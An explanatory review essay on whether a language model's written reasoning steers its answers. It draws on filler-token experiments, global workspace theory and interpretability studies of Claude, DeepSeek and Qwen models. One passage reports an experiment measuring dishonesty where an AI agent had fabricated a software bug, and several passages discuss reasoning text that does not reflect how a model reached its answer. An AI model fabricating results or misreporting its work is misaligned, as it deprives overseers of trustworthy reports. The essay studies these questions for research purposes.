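| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 41.9 |
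| Abstract tokens, full training | 90.8 | 144 | 50.5 |

With full training, the model scored within two points of written reasoning on both tests and used less than a tenth as many tokens on MATH-500. A model using about as many pause tokens did worse than the original model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of having tokens carry information, because the model with abstract tokens also received much more elaborate training.

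To test whether the sequence mattered, the researchers shuffled the abstract tokens before the model answered. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the original model. Cutting the sequence to 32 tokens lowered it to 84.6%. Both results suggest that the model uses what the tokens encode, but the drops could also come from disruption by unfamiliar sequences. For example, DeepSeek V3 did worse when Brauer and colleagues scrambled a count that contained no information about the question. Swapping the abstract sequences of two questions would be a better test, since both sequences would still have a familiar form.

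The IBM researchers also tried vocabularies of 1 to 512 abstract tokens and report that the same trends persisted. With a one-token vocabulary, a sequence can convey information only through its length. If the gains remain in that case, some of the benefit must come from the training or from the extra positions.

### Readable text and text that carries information

Whether a person can read a text does not determine whether it affects the model's answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes this distinction by using "reasoning text" for what a reader understands from the words as English, and "reasoning tokens" for the same symbols as a record that the model uses to continue its work from one pass to the next.

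Reasoning text can be readable, useful to the model, both or neither, and the experiments include examples of each. When the small Qwen model labelled the steps of its multiplication with words such as "digit" and "carry", its working was readable and the model used the values in it. Without the words, the working was much harder to read but just as useful to the model. A search trace from another maze was well formed and readable to a person who knew the notation, but it contained nothing about the maze in question. Dots are neither readable as reasoning nor informative.

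In the table below, passing results forward excludes storing them in the key-value cache. Even a dot's position can store results there, but doing so adds no serial depth. The entries describe what each method makes possible, which a trained model may not use. For instance, Coconut's thoughts can add depth, but the model barely needed them on the logic tasks. The entry for irrelevant text assumes the text is fixed in advance, so the model can't choose what to copy.

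| Added steps | Readable as reasoning? | Passes results forward through the next input? | Can add serial depth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | No | No | No |
| Pause tokens | No | No | No |
| Chain of thought | Yes | Yes, up to about 17 bits per token | Yes |
| Continuous thoughts | No, but researchers can decode some of them | Yes, a whole vector per thought | Yes |
| Abstract tokens | No | Yes, up to 6 bits per token with 64 tokens | Yes |
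| Irrelevant copied text | Yes, but about something else | No | No |

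## Whether content-free gains show that reasoning text does not steer control

Unlike a filler dot, a written reasoning step can carry a result forward for the model to use. This difference matters in the debate over whether language models have a global workspace, because the contents of a workspace must influence what the system does next. If written reasoning helped models only in the way dots do, by adding computation, it would not support the claim that they have a global workspace.

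### The theory and the condition at issue

Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited to one of its studies. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, for vision, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely independently. A shared store, the workspace, holds a small selection of information and makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop a neural version of the theory, think that being conscious of something means having it in the workspace. Other researchers think that experience requires more. That dispute doesn't matter here, because the question is only whether written reasoning does the workspace's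 job.

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a journal paper by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, describes a method for applying such theories to AI. Researchers derive a list of properties from a theory and then check which of them a system has. In the Anthropic collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long list four for global workspace theory:

- **Modules:** several specialised subsystems work in parallel.
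- **Bottleneck:** the subsystems share a workspace of limited capacity, so only some information gets in.
- **Global broadcast:** every module receives what the workspace holds.
- **State-dependent selection:** what enters next depends on what the workspace holds now, so the system can use its modules one after another on a complex task.

The argument about filler concerns state-dependent selection. Suppose a system has to name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. It queries its memory for the age and gets 86. With 86 in the workspace, it queries its memory for element 86 and gets radon. It could not have made the second query without the result of the first.

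### Why written reasoning seems to qualify

Within a single pass, a standard transformer only partly fits this description. Its attention depends on its current state, because each layer computes its queries from vectors that earlier layers have updated. But a workspace also sends information back to the modules that supplied it, while a transformer layer that adds a result to the residual stream never receives what later layers compute from it.

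Writing closes this loop, because every layer can respond to a written "86" at the next position. A token's small capacity also creates a bottleneck. On this view, the growing text is the workspace, and the model's layers and attention heads are the modules. The comparison is weakest for the modules, because a language model has no obvious division into specialised subsystems.

Language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and keep its observations, memories and plans as text, have a clearer division. In 2024, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that if global workspace theory is correct, developers could easily make language agents conscious, if they are not already. An agent may have a memory store and a separate planning step, and the text that passes between them can determine which one the program uses next. The argument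 depends on the text having this influence, because if an agent acted the same way whatever its plan contained, the plan would not be working as part of a workspace.

### The undermining argument

The gains from filler suggest an objection, which runs as follows:

1. Some language models answer more accurately after tokens that carry no information about the question.
2. Extra tokens can therefore help whatever their content, for example by giving the model more positions to compute in.
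3. Written reasoning also adds tokens, so it may help in the same way.
4. If it does, the words need not direct the model's work. They may be a by-product of computation that happens elsewhere.
5. The accuracy gain from written reasoning is therefore no evidence that the text controls what the model does next.

This conclusion is modest. It removes a piece of evidence for control by the text but does not show that such control is absent.

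Other findings give the argument some support. On easy questions, a model's answer is often fixed before it writes any reasoning. Small transformers trained on search records from the wrong mazes found more paths than those trained on correct records. In a 2025 position paper, Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, and his colleagues argued against treating the tokens before an answer as traces of thinking. A model trained on human explanations will produce text that resembles them, so we can't infer from the resemblance alone how the model reached its answer.

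The argument is strongest as a claim about the burden of proof. A model can write plausible reasoning and give a correct answer even if the reasoning did not produce the answer. Anyone who bases a workspace claim on written reasoning must therefore show that the content of the text affected the answer.

### Some of the gain or all of it

The opening premise, that content-free tokens improve performance, is true of some models on some tasks. It is less certain that extra computation explains the gains, since Qwen3-235B still improved on multiplication when its filler tokens had no access to the numbers. This doesn't undermine the argument, because a gain from some side effect of the added tokens would not depend on their meaning either.

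The inference from filler to written reasoning is weaker. On competition problems, filler gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 13% of the improvement that written reasoning gave it, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the reasoning gain comes from extra positions. Suppose a model solves a problem after a count to 300 and also after writing out a solution. Its success after the count doesn't show whether it followed its written steps the second time or again used only the extra positions.

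The 13% could also be too low, because some kinds of filler help more than others, and ordinary sentences might support hidden computation better than a count does. But to explain the whole gain this way, one would have to explain why much longer counts did not help more, and why words would be so much better than every filler researchers have tried.

A better test of whether reasoning text steers a model is to keep the token positions and change the text. When researchers altered a carried digit in a small model's multiplication, the product usually changed to match. When they replaced a planning sentence in a larger model's reasoning, its chance of reaching the right answer could change sharply. Both models still had positions to compute in, so the change in content must have caused these effects.

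These experiments do not cover every model or task, and the maze results show that training can produce a model whose text is irrelevant to its answer. The undermining argument is therefore right that each case needs its own evidence. But one such model is not a reason to think that reasoning text generally has no effect on answers.

### Not the only medium, or no influence

"The text need not steer" can mean that a model can work some things out without writing them down, which the filler experiments support. It can also mean that the words have no influence when the model does write them, which does not follow from those experiments. Someone who can multiply 17 by 6 mentally may still rely on written figures when multiplying two four-digit numbers.

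Sampled text can also record a random choice between methods, which fixed filler cannot do. After a given question and fifty dots, a model's vectors are the same on every run. If a problem allows two methods, the model may work on both at the dots' positions, but it cannot pick one at random there. When it samples the words "convert to decimal first", it records a choice that the question left open. Another run might produce a different plan for the later steps to follow.

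This also limits how far the argument applies to language agents. Suppose each call to an agent's model starts with a fresh context containing only the task and the agent's notes. The model keeps no hidden state between calls, so only the notes can carry results from one call to the next. If the notes were a row of dots, the new call would start with no record of earlier work. Even when the notes are meaningful, the model may still ignore them.

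Kambhampati's warning about traces of thinking mainly concerns how people interpret the text, not whether the text influences the model. A sequence of abstract tokens can guide a model's next steps even though nobody can read it as reasoning. State-dependent selection requires only that the text influence the model, so text that is unreadable or misleads people could still qualify.

### Passing on a result or using it

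Influencing the answer is not enough to meet the condition either. When researchers altered the product of a multiplication in text presented as an earlier thought, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the false number as its own result, but it may only have copied that number. The contents of a workspace should also change what the system looks up or calculates next, as the carried digit did.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes between these possibilities. It uses AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters whose modules can exchange information only through a workspace. One module reads facts about who holds each object, and another reads facts about where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both. For every token it writes, the model runs four rounds in which the modules read their memories and compete to place messages in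 the workspace.

In one of their examples, Jeff has the football with him in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In a second example, the donor, Bill has the football in the kitchen. He and Wu ran the model on the first example but replaced its message about who has the football with the donor's. The model's answer then shows what the receiving module did with the message.

| What the receiving module does | Answer |
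|---|---|
| Ignores the new message | Room |
| Passes on the donor's final answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

Across 2,048 such cases in four trained models, the answer matched the third row 97% of the time, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. The message worked by redirecting the look-up. When He and Wu kept the new message but restored the receiving module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in all but one case. When they kept the original message and installed only the changed queries, they reproduced the effect in all but one case.

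They also compared two workspace models that differed only in their training data. One passed on finished answers, and the other combined the message with its own memory. Both models were equally accurate, and switching the workspace off or doing an ordinary swap of messages affected them in the same way. Accuracy gains are therefore a poor guide to what a system does with its workspace, and the same caution applies to gains from written reasoning.

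The result bears on only a short sequence, because the test shows a single redirected look-up, in the last of four rounds. The modules then reset before the next token, so their only record of earlier tokens is the question and the answer so far. AFGW is also a tiny network built from separate modules, which ordinary language models don't have.

Researchers could test written reasoning in a similar way. In the Tesla example, they could change the written age from 86 to 79. A model that ignores the change will answer radon, one that copies the number will answer 79, and one that uses it to look up the element will answer gold, which is element 79.

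### Could filler processing meet the condition?

Someone who accepts the undermining argument might still think that a language model has a workspace, but that it is inside the model rather than in the text. Filler would then help by giving this workspace more room.

This argument has some merit. At a late dot, the model can attend to the question again and to whatever it has stored at earlier dots. The queries at that dot depend on its current vector, so if the vector represents 86 by layer 30, attention at layer 31 can search for something related to 86. In DeepSeek V3, readings on chains of equations showed later values in higher layers, as we would expect from this process. The process involves both state-dependent attention and a succession of queries.

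But each query takes at least one layer, so the number of layers limits how many queries can follow one another, however many dots there are. The model also cannot return to a lower layer, whereas a workspace in the brain can use the same module repeatedly. If the weights that link 86 to radon are in layer 20, and the model retrieves Tesla's age only in layer 30, it needs another copy of that link in a higher layer.

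The theory does not specify how many successive queries a task should require to count as "complex", so it does not determine whether a sequence of limited length meets the condition. Two or three successive look-ups fit within one pass. A 200-step calculation does not fit within one pass of a 60-layer model unless the model uses a parallel shortcut.

### Unspoken results inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that the invited commentaries discuss, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace inside Anthropic's Claude models. They wanted to find the internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it does.

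Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a vector in one layer affects the top layer, at the same position and at later ones. In the notation used for the residual stream, with L for the top layer, they computed one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, ℓ)

The Jacobian lens uses a matrix averaged over positions i, positions j at or after i, and 1,000 varied prompts. It reads a vector by multiplying it by this matrix and then converting the result into scores for words, as the model does at its top layer. The logit lens uses the same conversion without the matrix. Because of the averaging, the Jacobian lens picks out words that the model is generally disposed to write, now or later, when it has such a vector.

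So each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few of these directions the J-space. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's vectors. Meaningful content appears from about a third of the way up the layers until shortly before the top, where the vectors start to represent the model's next word.

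In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on 3² − 2. They read the vectors in the middle of the word "crookedly". Lower layers gave "arithmetic" and "math", and successively higher layers gave "nine" and then "seven". The last few layers gave the rest of the word "crookedly".

The copied sentence resembles filler because its words are the same whatever the sum. The model was doing arithmetic at a position where the visible text was unrelated to it, but the researchers did not test whether the model needed the extra positions. Nine and seven appeared in successive layers at a single position, so one pass through the layers was enough for both steps.

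Further tests show that such states can affect the answer. The model normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at lower layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept to find the answer.

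The contents of the J-space also depend on the task. A model that continues a passage with fixed line lengths must keep track of how many characters each line contains. Numbers appeared in the J-space when the model was asked how long the line was, but not when it only had to continue the text. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65, but did not affect where it broke the line when it was just continuing the text. The model can therefore use information automatically without placing it in the J-space, and bring it in when a question requires it.

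A training experiment gives further evidence that a model's behavior can be controlled without visible text. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions, on summaries of work in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug. Training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, even though it wrote no reflections during the test. When the researchers removed the J-space directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22.

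These results suggest that a language model can control its next step without writing. They involve only short sequences, so they do not support the claim that writing is unnecessary.

### Writing results down and reading them back

Gurnee and colleagues themselves give text an important role. A model without loops can imitate a recurrent process for only as many steps as it has layers. They argue that to go on longer, it has to write intermediate results into its context and read them back at later positions. They suggest that this writing and rereading may itself be one of the ways the model uses its workspace.

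One of their experiments supports this account. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a range of layers did much less harm on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. If the written steps were only a by-product of work done in the J-space, removing that work should have harmed both kinds of answer about equally. The pattern makes more sense if the text stores results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its internal states.

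The procedure may exaggerate the difference, though. To avoid blocking words the model was about to write, the researchers spared any word among its ten most likely next tokens. An intermediate result is often the next token in a written solution, so the model could keep it at that position, but the same result is never spared in a direct answer.

Dehaene and Naccache call transformers' lack of self-sustaining recurrent activity a key difference from the brain. In their theory, loops between brain areas keep information in the workspace, while each pass through a transformer goes in only one direction. They think the difference may be smaller because successive layers carry out serial steps, so depth may stand in for time. They add that it may also be smaller because, as long as the model keeps producing tokens, its output forms a loop that links its present internal states to past and future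 ones. A model can use its layers to process filler in a prompt, but the filler does not provide this loop because the experimenter chose every token in advance.

Dehaene and colleagues also describe a preliminary test of whether the J-space can hold information over a delay. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, with distracting words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Removing J-space content made it harder for the model to complete sequences with longer gaps, but not those with no gap. If this result holds, the J-space helps connect information across unrelated words. However, holding or retrieving a word across a gap is a simpler task than using one result to find the next.

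Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some internal states are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they think the study strongly supports this. A stronger claim is that these states form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms and present contents that influence what enters next. They see signs of such a stream but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including modules that all receive its contents.

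The evidence for state-dependent selection, one of the stronger claims, is thinner than the evidence that privileged states exist. The best example is Opus 4.5 computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the J-space, 21 reached the top rank first, then 42 in higher layers, and 49 only near the end. Butlin et al. accept that earlier states shape later ones in such cases, but they point out that this does not show that the contents of the J-space as a whole affect what enters next. They add that nobody yet knows how information enters the J-space.

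Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, though he takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. He and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They had some success with verbal reports and with asking the model to hold a concept in mind, but the arithmetic test did not replicate. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. So the results that best show one step leading to another replicated least well. Nanda thinks that mistakes in the replication, easy test questions or a weaker model could explain this.

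He also gives a reason to expect text to matter. Writing lets models take more sequential steps, so they have an incentive to write down intermediate results, most of all on the hardest tasks. But as larger models fit more steps into a single pass, their text may reveal less of their reasoning.

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Mamba models, which carry a state from each position to the next. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, they recovered intermediate concepts better from this state than from the residual stream on all six kinds of task tested. The state provides some of the recurrence that Dehaene and Naccache find missing, but it passes only to the same layer at the next position. A result from a high layer therefore still needs a written token to reach a low one.

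Editing these states had a less orderly effect. Suppose a question asks for the language of a country that the model must infer. If an edit changes that unspoken country from Brazil to Mexico, the answer should become Spanish. On such tasks, Wang and Reid found that the models often wrote the edited concept itself, which would be "Mexico" in this example. In those cases, the edit made the new concept available to the model, but the model did not use it for the next look-up. An intermediate concept can therefore be readable and still fail the workspace condition, just as a copied number in reasoning text can.

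### Three positions on what the text does

People who accept most of these findings can still disagree about the role of written reasoning. Some hold that text steers the model, meaning that what it writes largely determines what it works on next. Others hold that text is mostly a by-product of internal work. A third view is that a model can direct its own work internally for as many steps as its layers allow, and that text lets it continue beyond that point.

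| Position | What it has trouble explaining | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text steers | Models settle on answers to easy questions before they write, and unspoken concepts change their answers | On hard problems, models reach the same answers after someone replaces their written results |
| Text is mostly a by-product | Changing a carried digit or a plan changes the result | On hard problems, answers follow the edited text even when the number of positions stays the same |
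| Internal control up to a limit, extended by text | DeepSeek-R1 adopted false results on word problems it could solve by itself | Models depend on text no more on long serial problems than on ones they can answer directly |

The strict version of the view that text steers the model is untenable, because in the spider example an unwritten step changes the answer. A weaker version, in which text steers the model when the model needs it, is close to the third position.

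The by-product view fits easy multiple-choice questions, where much of the reasoning comes after the model's answer is already fixed. As a general account, it conflicts with the experiments in which editing the text changed the outcome. Its supporters could reply that those experiments used a narrow multiplication task or problems chosen because the outcome was uncertain. To support the view on harder problems, they would need to show that a capable model does about as well when its reasoning is replaced with text of the same length from another problem. Filler is a crude version of that replacement, and on competition problems it produced far worse results than written reasoning.

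The third position explains more of the evidence, but experiments can test only part of it. The limit on serial steps follows from the architecture, so if a standard transformer reliably solved a very long serial problem after a fixed sequence of dots, researchers would conclude that it had found a parallel shortcut, not that it had passed the limit. Experiments can test the prediction that models will rely more on text once a task exceeds what they can do internally.

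Questions that require a chain of recalled facts would be a good test, because the best model in Ryan Greenblatt's experiments could answer some with two or three look-ups without writing out the steps, but scored at or near chance with four. A researcher could let a model write out its steps on questions of each length, replace one written fact with a false one, and see whether the next look-up uses the false fact. If text extends internal control, the edits should change more answers on four-step questions than on two-step ones. If they change about the same share at every length, models use text by habit, whether or not they need it. If they change hardly any answers even at four steps, this would be the best evidence so far for the by-product view.
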